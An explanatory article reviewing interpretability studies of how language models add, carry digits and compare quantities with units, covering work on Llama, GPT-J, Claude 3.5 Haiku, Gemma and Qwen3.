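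The researchers chose the cutoff for including a neuron by eye. They think they missed some neurons with long periods, because when they kept only the 28 they had selected, the errors came mostly when both numbers were large. They did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. They are also unsure how Llama numbers the weekdays. When they transferred weekday sums into addition prompts, the answers came out 4 too high.

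The researchers also tried to control the answer by setting the positions on the circles directly. This worked well on average, but only after they made the circles ten times their natural size, and it largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". For this reason, they call their story "compelling, but incomplete" in Goodfire's less technical account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

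### One neuron, two descriptions

Suppose a neuron is most active when a sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a remainder heuristic, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* would place it in the period-5 cluster of an adder.

The labelling procedure of Nikankin and colleagues can give a neuron with a wave-like activation the same label as one that responds only to a single remainder. Suppose a neuron's activation is a pure wave, $\cos(72°\times(s-3))$ for a sum *s*. It is 1.00 when *s* leaves remainder 3 after being divided by 5, 0.31 at remainders 2 and 4, and -0.81 at remainders 0 and 1. The prompts with the highest activation are exactly those with remainder 3, so the neuron passes the 60% test perfectly and gets the label. The label records where the wave peaks but omits the smaller positive activation at nearby remainders and the negative activation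 at the rest.

Those omitted parts matter for whether the mechanism is an algorithm or a set of heuristics. Neurons with different peaks can share one formula and combine to represent any position on the circle, whereas there is no reason to expect a list of separate rules to follow a wave. Du and colleagues exchanged neighbouring digits easily, which favours the wave description for at least some neurons.

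In both accounts, attention heads also bring the two numbers to the last token around the middle of the network, before a small share of MLP neurons produces the answer through many partial contributions. Llama has already computed much of the result of a sum or calendar question by the end of layer 18. This supports the idea that many of the later "heuristics" about results only turn a finished sum into a token, as step 4 does in GPT-J.

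### Where the two accounts conflict

Some of the published heuristics don't fit the circles in the helix. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron for differences divisible by 8, but none of the circles has a period of 8. Their neuron for differences from 150 to 180 is also hard to explain. A wave with period 100 that peaks in that range would peak again from 50 to 80. A wave with period 300 would avoid this, but it stays above half its height for 100 numbers in a row, so the neuron would have to respond only near the peak or combine several waves. It could do either, but the rotation account doesn't imply that it would.

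Part of this conflict may come from the different ranges of numbers tested. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only numbers below 100, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* goes up to 100 in its main addition task. Nikankin and colleagues went up to 300. GPT-J's number vectors also change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. So a model could add small numbers by rotation and need additional rules for larger ones.

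The two accounts differ more clearly on the other operators. Rotation can subtract by turning the other way, but it does not multiply. On the period-10 circle, adding the angles of 7 and 8 gives the angle of 5, the last digit of 15, whereas 7 × 8 ends in 6. The list of heuristics covers all four operators, but the rotation studies offer no comparable account of multiplication or division. The helix's poor scores on two such tasks suggest that such an account would need more than these circles.

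In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied products of a number below 100 and a single digit in Gemma4-12B-it, an open model from Google. In layers where probes often could not yet identify the exact product, they could read its rough size, and the right answer was usually among a small set of candidates. This resembles the mixture of rough size and finer detail in addition. But the activity that controls the product was weaker and more spread out across layers than for sums, so the researchers did not find one compact stage that multiplies.

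GPT-J loses a quarter of its performance when waves replace the real neurons. Narrow rules could account for the loss, but so could waves with periods that the formula leaves out, such as the 20 and 50 that appeared in Llama. Many slightly inaccurate fits could also add up to a wrong answer, as small errors in queries, keys and values seem to have done in the induction experiment. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know which sums fail after the replacement, which Kantamneni and Tegmark did not report.

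### An experiment that could separate them

A direct comparison would replace the same neurons in the same model with either heuristic rules or wave formulas. Each heuristic replacement would give a fixed output when the neuron's labeled rule applies and none otherwise. Each wave formula would have the same number of adjustable values as the heuristic version. Researchers would fit both versions on some pairs of numbers up to 300 and measure accuracy on the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark did roughly the wave-formula half of this for two-digit sums in GPT-J, but none of the studies discussed here tests the two descriptions against each other.

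If the waves did better, the sums that still failed would be the most informative. The model would have narrow rules alongside its adder if the failures were mainly on differences divisible by 8, and restoring the original neurons with that label fixed those cases and few others. Imprecise waves would be the better explanation if the failures were mostly answers off by 10, whatever the numbers.

In a related test, Juan and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find directions in the residual stream that control the answer, then ranked them by how closely they matched the Fourier features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 best-matching directions out of 16 recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma4-12B-it, the 11 best-matching directions out of 22 recovered about 23%, the other 11 recovered about 7%, and only all 22 together produced the full effect. Setting the Fourier features directly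 made the intended number the top choice in 52% of cases in Llama, but in only about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance.

These results support rotation in Llama, although even its best-matching directions overlapped only modestly with the Fourier features. They count against a simple version of rotation in Gemma, which may need a different method because it writes numbers one digit at a time. But Gemma's failure to fit the circles does not make its mechanism a bag of heuristics. Swapping activity along the same 22 directions changed the answer to the intended one in 83% of text additions and 86% of text subtractions, on pairs of problems that the researchers had not used to find the directions. The mechanism is general because it works for so many different answers, even though nobody has yet found a short formula for it.

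## Digits and carries: Claude 3.5 Haiku and longer sums

When a column of digits adds up to 10 or more, a carry is added to the column on its left. In 147 + 255, the last column carries a 1 into the middle column, which then adds up to 10 and carries a 1 into the first, so the answer starts with 4 instead of 3. A model that handled each digit by a separate rule would get this sum wrong unless it also passed carries between columns, so sums with carries are a good test of whether a model has a real addition procedure.

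### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and fairly small Anthropic model, completes "calc: 36+59=". They drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which internal features activated which others on that prompt.

The graph shows several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. Another gives a somewhat more precise estimate of the size. A third uses only the last digits to compute that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later features combine these results into 95.

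This account has no separate step for the carry. As in addition by rotation, once the last digit is known, an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to determine the sum. Here the estimate is 92, and 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is less than 5 away from it.

The last-digit path depends on *lookup features*, each of which responds to a particular combination, such as 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose it receives *g*(*a*) from the first number and *h*(*b*) from the second. Whatever *g* and *h* are,

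$$[g(1)+h(4)]+[g(2)+h(3)]=[g(1)+h(3)]+[g(2)+h(4)]$$

Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each digit and is active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four contributions. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. But one feature can detect a particular pair, and a later feature can collect all the pairs with the same result. Like most people, Haiku has memorised the addition table for single digits. Its features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on.

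To test the graph, the researchers reversed groups of features, setting each to the negative of its normal activation. Reversing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two paths therefore seem largely separate, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one of them is disrupted.

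Each lookup feature covers very few pairs of digits, but it also works in text that looks nothing like a sum. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where one observation had begun at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that the new one would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a volume published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

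When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for its answer of 95 contained the same estimates and lookups as the graph for the sum alone. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, and nothing in training forced those explanations to match how it adds.

### What the graph leaves out

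To build the graph, Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that approximates the model's MLPs using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add a correction at every layer for the prompt they are studying. As Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, this preserves the MLPs' original outputs. They also hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed. The effect of one feature *s* on a later feature *t* is then a simple product,

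$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. These products are the lines in the graph. A full graph can have millions of them, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence other nodes but have no inputs. They make the graph reproduce the model's output exactly, however much the features miss. Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model matched that model's next token on only half of the test prompts. In one case, a user sent Haiku a message with scrambled letters asking it to write malware, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't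 trace where the refusal came from.

Some of what the error nodes contain may be narrow, because Ameisen and colleagues think the transcoder is too small to have a feature for every concept the model knows. But the graphs also omit general mechanisms, because they don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. On a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" twice, the graph shows that the second "Sally" comes from the first, but not the matching step that makes induction work.

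The method may also make a mechanism look more like a collection of narrow rules than it is. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to produce narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that Haiku adds with a "graph of heuristics", in which simple rules about the inputs feed more complex rules about the result. They acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation.

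### Unreliable parts in a reliable whole

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes Haiku's two paths for addition as a coalition, in which each path makes up for what the other lacks. The paper uses the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for concluding that a model can't really add because its answer depends on a crude estimate. Such an inference often works for people, though. A pupil who adds whenever a word problem contains "more" probably doesn't understand the problem.

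People who can explain a procedure can usually carry it out, and their explanation normally describes what they do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* suggests that separate mechanisms may support these two abilities in a language model, so a correct explanation of addition from Haiku is poor evidence of how it gets its answers.

Queloz and Beckmann are right that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole, but one graph for one sum can't show that Haiku's combination of parts is reliable. That depends on whether the table of last digits is complete and whether the estimate is always off by less than 5. If both hold, estimating the sum, looking up the last digit, and taking the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit is a short procedure that works for every two-digit sum, so it would count as an algorithm.

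The procedure does not extend easily to longer numbers. For a sum near 500,000, an error of less than 5 is less than one part in 100,000. A model that can't estimate the sum that precisely needs some way to handle the digits in between.

### Separate neurons for each digit

One solution would be to compute each digit separately. *Modular Arithmetic* looked for groups of neurons that do this in models that produce a three-digit answer as a single token. It used 1,000 additions without carries to score every MLP neuron in the middle and later layers for each column. A neuron scored highly for the ones column if its activation reliably distinguished, say, 7 + 1 in that column from other digit pairs.

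They then swapped one group's activity between two sums. For example, they ran 347 + 231, which is 578, but gave the ones group its activations from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the model should answer 573. The table shows how often a swap produced exactly the intended answer, over 200 pairs of sums:

| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
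| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Changing one chosen digit while leaving the other two intact is a demanding test, so these rates are good evidence of some separation. But the groups are large. In Llama-3-8B, about 60% of a layer's neurons belonged to one of them on average. The separation was also incomplete. Swapping the ones group raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised that of an answer with a changed tens digit by 11 points.

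The researchers suggest that some of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found are parts of these digit mechanisms. A neuron for even results was in the ones group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Many of the heuristics would then share a purpose. This explanation fits less well for the neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180, because that range depends on two digits at once.

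The researchers also tested whether the ones group passes on a carry. They again ran 347 + 231, but replaced the ones group's activity with its activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. This would change the answer from 578 to 582 with the carry, or to 572 without it. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the last digit changed but the carry mostly did not reach the tens digit. Swapping the tens group gave a similar result for the hundreds digit. The researchers concluded that a separate mechanism probably handles carries, but they did not look for it.

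### Looking one digit ahead

Some models write numbers one digit at a time from left to right, so they must choose the first digit before they have written the columns that determine its carry. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that these models look only one column ahead.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits, 4 and 9, add up to 13, which produces a carry whatever happens in the ones column, so the first digit of the answer is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which produces a carry only if the ones column adds 1. It does, because 7 + 5 is 12, so the answer is 402. For this second sum, a model that uses only the tens digits to work out the carry can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

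With two numbers, this happens only when the digits in the next column add up to exactly 9. Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on 100 sums of each of five kinds, and the errors in the first digit fell where the rule predicts:

| Tens column | Example | First digit |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up to less than 9, no carry from the ones | 231 + 124 = 355 | Reliable |
| Adds up to less than 9, carry from the ones | 236 + 125 = 361 | Reliable |
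| Adds up to more than 9 | 252 + 163 = 415 | Reliable |
| Adds up to 9, no carry from the ones | 256 + 142 = 398 | Error-prone |
| Adds up to 9, carry from the ones | 246 + 155 = 401 | Error-prone |

The overall error rate fits less well than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They treat the 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, so a model that guesses only when the total is 9 should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. With one, they scored 98.0% and 97.5%. But 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so if the digits are evenly spread, a model that guesses on those pairs should be right only about 95% of the time.

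Gemma therefore does better than strict one-digit lookahead allows, and probably has some information about the ones column. Probes trained on its activity as it wrote the first digit identified the answer's last digit less than 24% of the time. However, the model only needs to detect whether there is a carry, which takes much less information than identifying the digit.

Adding more numbers makes the problem more common because carries can be larger. With four numbers, the ones column can carry as much as 3, so a tens total ending in 7, 8 or 9 isn't enough to determine the next carry. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, and the carry could be 2 or 3. Both models got the first digit wrong more often on sums with more numbers, roughly as the rule predicts. With eight or more numbers, the models did somewhat worse than predicted.

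Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits per token, has the same difficulty at the boundary between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, a carry from the tens column passes through hundreds digits that add up to 9. On 100 such sums, Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. The tens and hundreds digits of each number are in the same token, so Llama seems to look ahead only one column for a carry, rather than one token.

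One-digit lookahead is a heuristic, but it is also a cut-down version of a carry-lookahead adder. It checks whether the next column produces a carry, but leaves out the longer checks for carries that start further to the right. The checks these models lack are more of the same general computation. The resulting errors all fit one short description, whereas a bag of unrelated rules would be more likely to produce scattered errors.

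Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead. Their sums also required an immediate answer, with no written steps.

### A small network that represents the carry

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found a carry that they could change inside a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters, trained only to multiply four-digit numbers. None of the experiments described above found such a carry.

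Multiplication produces much larger carries than addition. For 47 × 36, the ones column is 7 × 6 = 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The tens column is 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45, and the carry makes it 49, so we write 9 and carry 4 again. The hundreds column is 4 × 3 = 12, plus 4, which gives 1,692. In general, if $S_c$ is the sum of the products in column *c* and $\gamma_c$ is the carry into it, then

$$d_c=(S_c+\gamma_c)\bmod 10,\qquad \gamma_{c+1}=\left\lfloor\frac{S_c+\gamma_c}{10}\right\rfloor$$

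where $d_c$ is the digit we write and the half-brackets mean rounding down. In the training problems, the carry could be as high as 30.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the numbers were formatted. With a space between all the digits, three networks got 89%, 80% and 78% of new problems completely right. Without spaces, a single network got 1%. The researchers suggest that a space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one, but they haven't tested this against other explanations.

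At each of these spaces, the network's activity lies on a ring, and its angle corresponds to the carry into the next column. To test whether the network uses this angle, the researchers paired problems that had different carries but nearly always the same column sum. If the column sum is 42, for instance, a carry of 10 gives the digit 2 and a carry of 5 gives 7. They then copied the activity at the space before the thousands digit from one problem to the other. The digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 46% of cases when they copied the activity after the third layer, and in 84% when they copied it after the fifth.

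The test worked less well for some of the higher columns. For the ten-thousands digit, the network first builds the carry at a neighbouring position, then moves it. The researchers can't yet tell whether the activity they copied represents the carry alone or the column's total including the carry, because the paired problems had the same column sums. They also don't know how the network computes the carry, which could involve many narrow lookups.

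The network's remaining errors were nearly always off by one in a middle digit, as we would expect if its carries are sometimes off by one. The network also places the digits on a circle, so a slightly wrong angle for a digit would have the same effect. Satariyan and colleagues don't think their results contradict the bag of heuristics in Llama, because ordinary training text never requires a model to represent carries systematically.

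### Carrying in written steps

The small network reached 100% accuracy when the researchers trained it to write out its working. Writing out the steps lets the model start from the right, so it doesn't need to look ahead. For 147 + 255, it can write that 7 + 5 is 12, then that 4 + 5 + 1 is 10, then that 1 + 2 + 1 is 4. Each step needs only a small sum and the carry already written in the step before. The written steps could then follow the school algorithm even if the model looks up each small sum.

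Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether a language model uses the carries it writes down when adding two numbers of two, four or six digits. The study followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through three successive stages of training: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

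Probes could read the carries from the model's activity about equally well after the first and last stages, but Dalton could not reliably control them. Dalton tested this on 64 pairs of problems in which changing one carry should change only one digit of the answer. A version of distributed alignment search produced the right complete answer for 1 pair after the first stage and 8 after the last, while activation patching produced it for none. The model may spread the carry over many components, or these methods may have been applied to the wrong parts of the model.

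The written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton let the fully trained model continue from a partly written solution but stopped it from attending to a chosen passage. Hiding a passage that used a carry disrupted the corresponding digit about as often as hiding a random passage. Also hiding the passage that calculated the carry disrupted the digit significantly more often than hiding two random passages. The model can probably recover a carry from the sentence before, so hiding one mention is not enough.

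The model's written working also became more useful during training. Dalton had each of the three versions of the model read solutions written by the others and give the final answer. All three were more accurate when the solutions came from the fully trained version.

This is some evidence that the model does part of the procedure through its text, unlike Haiku, which described the school method only after it gave its answer. But hiding the two carry passages also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so losing the carry can't explain the whole effect. Dalton also points out that the model might be using the written steps to check an answer, or reading the answer off them, rather than calculating from them.

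## Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m: heuristics tested on what the correct rule leaves unexplained

110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m, even though 110 is the larger number. To get this right, a model has to combine each number with its unit. It could convert both lengths to metres and compare them, or it could use rougher cues, such as which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit.

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Mutsumi Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the arithmetic and Othello studies, researchers looked for rules inside a model and then measured how much of its behaviour those rules covered. Sasaki and colleagues instead started from the correct rule, measured how much of the model's preferences it failed to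 predict, and tested how much of that gap simple cues could explain. The remainder here is unexplained variation in the model's answers, right and wrong, rather than performance lost in an ablation.

### The Quantity Margin

The models completed prompts such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m? The answer is", with numbers from 0.001 to 10,000. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two numbers, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of their units in some base unit. If the base unit is the metre, *s* is 0.01 for centimetres. The sign of the *Quantity Margin* gives the correct answer:

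$$QM=(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2)$$

The logarithms are to base 10. The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is 2.04 - 0.08 = 1.96 and the unit difference is -2 - 0 = -2. The margin is -0.04, so the second length is slightly larger.

All seven models did worse as the margin approached zero. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other. When the larger was less than about 1.6 times the smaller (a margin within 0.2 of zero), accuracy was 75% to 79%. Answering with the letter A or B instead of the full quantity raised accuracy to between 79% and 82%.

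Metric length units differ by a factor of at least 10. If two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the one with the larger unit must have the smaller number, so the number and the unit favour opposite answers. Sasaki and colleagues varied the differences in number and unit separately and found that errors were concentrated where the two nearly cancelled. But a model that converted both lengths slightly inaccurately would also fail mainly on close comparisons, so we can't infer from this pattern which method the model uses.

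### A definition based on the task

Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a simple cue that, used alone, gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. "Choose the larger number" is a heuristic because it fails on 110 cm and 1.2 m, and "choose the larger unit" is one because it fails on 150 cm and 1.2 m. The sign of the Quantity Margin always gives the right answer, so it is not a heuristic.

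Nikankin and colleagues instead identified heuristics in arithmetic from when individual neurons fire. With the task-based definition, researchers can list the cues before they look inside a model and compare them with the correct rule. The definition also includes much broader rules. "Choose the larger number" applies to every comparison, whereas a neuron that fires for differences between 150 and 180 is relevant to few subtractions. Even a conversion rule that failed on only one pair would count as a heuristic under the task-based definition.

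### How much of the remainder the cues predict

The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred the first quantity over the second as its answer by subtracting the second's average log-probability per token from the first's. They then fitted regressions on 20,000 comparisons to predict this preference from a weighted sum of cues, and tested them on 5,000 others.

A regression's R² is the share of the variation in preferences that it predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average preference, and a negative score is worse than that. *Partial R²* measures how much of the remainder a set of cues fills:

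$$R^2_{\text{partial}}=\frac{R^2_{\text{rule and cues}}-R^2_{\text{rule}}}{1-R^2_{\text{rule}}}$$

For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the Quantity Margin alone had an R² of 0.690, which left 0.310 of the variance unexplained. Adding all the heuristic cues raised the R² to about 0.887, a gain of 0.197, which is 63.4% of the unexplained variance.

The table shows the results for several sets of cues. "Close comparisons" are those with a margin within 0.2 of zero.

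| Cues | R², all comparisons | Share of remainder filled | R², close comparisons | Share of remainder filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 63.4% | 0.687 | 68.0% |
| Number and unit differences in coarse steps | 0.836 | 47.2% | 0.749 | 74.0% |
| Signs of the number and unit differences | 0.817 | 43.9% | 0.763 | 69.5% |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 7.1% | 0.063 | 4.3% |
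| Both quantities on a shared scale | 0.692 | 0.7% | 0.035 | 1.3% |
| Quantity Margin alone | 0.690 | | 0.022 | |

The signs, which indicate only which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit, explain 43.9% of what the correct rule leaves unexplained. The sizes of the two quantities after conversion to a common unit explain almost nothing beyond the Quantity Margin.

Besides number and unit cues, the full set behind the 63.4% figure includes particular pairs of units and coarse facts about the converted quantities, such as whether the first length is over 10 metres. With so many cues, a regression can approximate both the correct rule and departures from it. This probably explains why the full set predicts nearly as much without the Quantity Margin as with it.

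The full set explained between 56.5% and 72.2% of what the correct rule left unexplained in the six models with reported results for this comparison. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it also explained more than 60% in all five groups of metric and imperial length and mass units. But when metric and imperial lengths were mixed, the two signs explained only 14.1%, and their R² on close comparisons was -0.060. A metre is only 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger is much less informative there.

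### What a straight line misses

The exact number and unit differences explained only 7.1% of what the correct rule left unexplained, while their signs explained 43.9% despite containing less information. This is probably because a model's preference doesn't grow linearly with the Quantity Margin. A linear regression on the margin predicts that the preference changes as much between margins of 2 and 4 as between 0 and 2. A model whose preference levels off at 2 won't fit that prediction, even if it follows the correct rule perfectly.

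A straight line also fits close comparisons badly. Their margins are all near zero, so the regression predicts nearly the same preference for all of them. Even a model that switched sharply to the right answer at zero would get a low R². The score of 0.022 therefore understates how much the correct rule explains.

Sasaki and colleagues repeated the regressions with S-shaped curves and with small neural networks, both of which can represent a preference that levels off:

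| Information given | S-curves, all | S-curves, close | Networks, all | Networks, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity Margin | 0.827 | 0.091 | 0.865 | 0.356 |
| Both quantities on a shared scale | 0.712 | 0.038 | 0.873 | 0.359 |
| Number and unit differences | 0.816 | 0.731 | 0.957 | 0.736 |

Fitting a curve instead of a straight line accounts for much of the original remainder without any heuristics. The fit of the correct rule alone rises from 0.690 to 0.827 with an S-curve, which explains 44% of the remainder, and to 0.865 with a network, which explains 56%. So we can't read the 63.4% as the share of the remainder that heuristics cause, because a curved version of the correct rule could explain some of the same variation.

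The networks allow a better comparison because the number and unit differences add up to the Quantity Margin. A network that receives both differences therefore has all the information in the correct rule, plus how the margin divides between number and unit. This extra information raises the R² from 0.865 to 0.957, which accounts for about 68% of the variance that the margin alone leaves unexplained, or about 59% on close comparisons. The two quantities on a shared scale also determine the margin, but using them as inputs barely improves on using the margin alone.

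The model's preference therefore depends on how a comparison is written. "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "1.1 m or 1.2 m" have the same margin, so a model that converted exactly and then compared would treat them alike. But a small network can represent many functions besides a sum of simple cues. A model that converts imprecisely would also tend to be less certain when the units differ, so its preference would show the same kind of dependence.

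Comparisons with matching units, such as "1.1 m or 1.2 m", also complicate the result because the number cue is always right for them. The signs could predict preferences on close comparisons partly because the model strongly prefers the right answer when the units match and has a weaker preference when they differ. The experiment with separately varied differences included matching units, but the researchers do not report regression scores separately for matching and different units. A stricter test would use the cues to predict which individual comparisons a model gets wrong.

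Digit patterns explain much less. Replacing the number difference with differences in the first digit or in the number of digits gave an R² of at most 0.186 on close comparisons. When the order of the two quantities was swapped, Qwen3-4B-Base chose the same quantity 93.9% of the time, so a preference for the first or second position explains few of its answers.

### Swapping the number and unit differences

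A regression on a model's outputs does not show how the model produces them, so the researchers used distributed alignment search, the method that located sums and months in Llama, to test whether the model represents the two differences internally. The method learned one set of directions in the model's activity for the number difference and another for the unit difference.

Suppose the model is comparing 2 cm with 3 m. The researchers replace its number difference with the one from "500 cm or 5 m", where the first number is 100 times larger. They replace its unit difference with the one from "7 mm or 2 cm", where the first unit is 10 times smaller. Together, the new differences imply the first quantity is 10 times larger. If the swap works, the model should choose the first quantity, although 2 cm is shorter than 3 m.

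They trained the method on 20,000 such cases and tested it on 1,000 others. Half of the swaps should have changed the answer and half should not have, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit, when the model has read both quantities. In the main experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, the swaps at that token succeeded 87.9% of the time in layer 8 and 93.9% in layer 16.

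The researchers also learned directions for other variables. A further test gave every method the same pairs of starting comparisons and target answers, so that no method had easier cases. The averages over layers 18, 20 and 22 were:

| Variables swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Both quantities on a shared scale | 80.8% |
| Number difference and the size of each unit | 80.5% |
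| Both numbers and the sizes of both units | 77.7% |

Success fell to about chance in two control experiments. One swapped the sources, so the directions for the number difference received activity from the comparison meant for the unit difference. The other used random directions. The number and unit differences also did best across several models, groups of units and numbers of directions.

Alignment methods can succeed too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted non-linear maps can align any algorithm with any network. In its experiments, such maps reached near-perfect scores even on networks with random weights. Sasaki and colleagues allowed only linear directions, which makes such spurious alignments much harder to find. Their tests with random directions show that the method does not work with just any direction, but they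 did not test directions trained on a network with random weights.

The swaps are also weak evidence on whether the model combines the two differences as heuristics. The researchers computed each target answer with the correct rule, adding the differences exactly and checking the sign of the total. A high success rate therefore shows that the model has usable information about both differences and often gives the answer that the correct rule requires.

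A model could use these two variables to compare quantities exactly, without heuristics. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first number is about 92 times the second, but the second unit is 100 times the first. Since 92 is less than 100, the second length is larger. This method never converts the quantities to a common unit, so the poor results for shared-scale quantities are not evidence against it, though they are evidence against an exact algorithm that does convert them. The evidence for heuristics comes from the regressions, where coarse versions of the differences predict preferences better than exact versions in a straight-line fit.

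Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism, and that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in one model. They claim that number and unit cues describe the model's behaviour better than the alternatives they tested.

### An earlier comparison circuit

Early research on how language models compare numbers used smaller models and simpler prompts. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". On average, the model gave later years 81.7 percentage points more total probability than earlier ones. A circuit of attention heads and four late MLPs kept 89.5% of this difference.

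The heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. No single neuron can do this because its value vector is fixed, but the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons in one MLP roughly favoured years after the starting year.

The circuit also worked on some other prompts, such as price ranges. On a rising sequence of years, it kept only 67.8% of the model's performance. Adding one MLP and two attention heads raised this to 90.3%, so most of the shortfall came from leaving out these three components. The study does not establish what they compute.

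GPT-2 also used the circuit where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still favoured later years. Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation. It handles many starting years and several kinds of sentence, but the model doesn't reliably favour smaller numbers when the comparison calls for them.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model picked the larger number in all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model encodes the sizes of the two numbers along separate directions. Some neurons in the next MLP then compare the numbers only within limited ranges. Neurons one layer later combine these local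 results into a signal for which number is larger across the whole range.

Many of the local neurons look like heuristics individually, but together they take part in a comparison that never fails on these inputs. Freezing 12 neurons across the two layers greatly weakened the effect of swapping the numbers' representations. The researchers do not claim that the model needs this route, since it may have others. The result still suggests that Qwen3's errors in comparing lengths arise mostly in combining numbers with units, though the models differ and the lengths include many more kinds of number.

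### Information that a model doesn't use

A model can have the information for an exact comparison and still answer badly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only 50% to 70% correctly. Linear probes identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The models made no errors when both numbers used the same notation.

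Two of the models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number, which is the simplest kind of heuristic. The probes could still recover the right answer from both. In Qwen3, swapping the shared-scale quantities worked 80.8% of the time, so it may also have information about converted sizes that only partly affects its answers.

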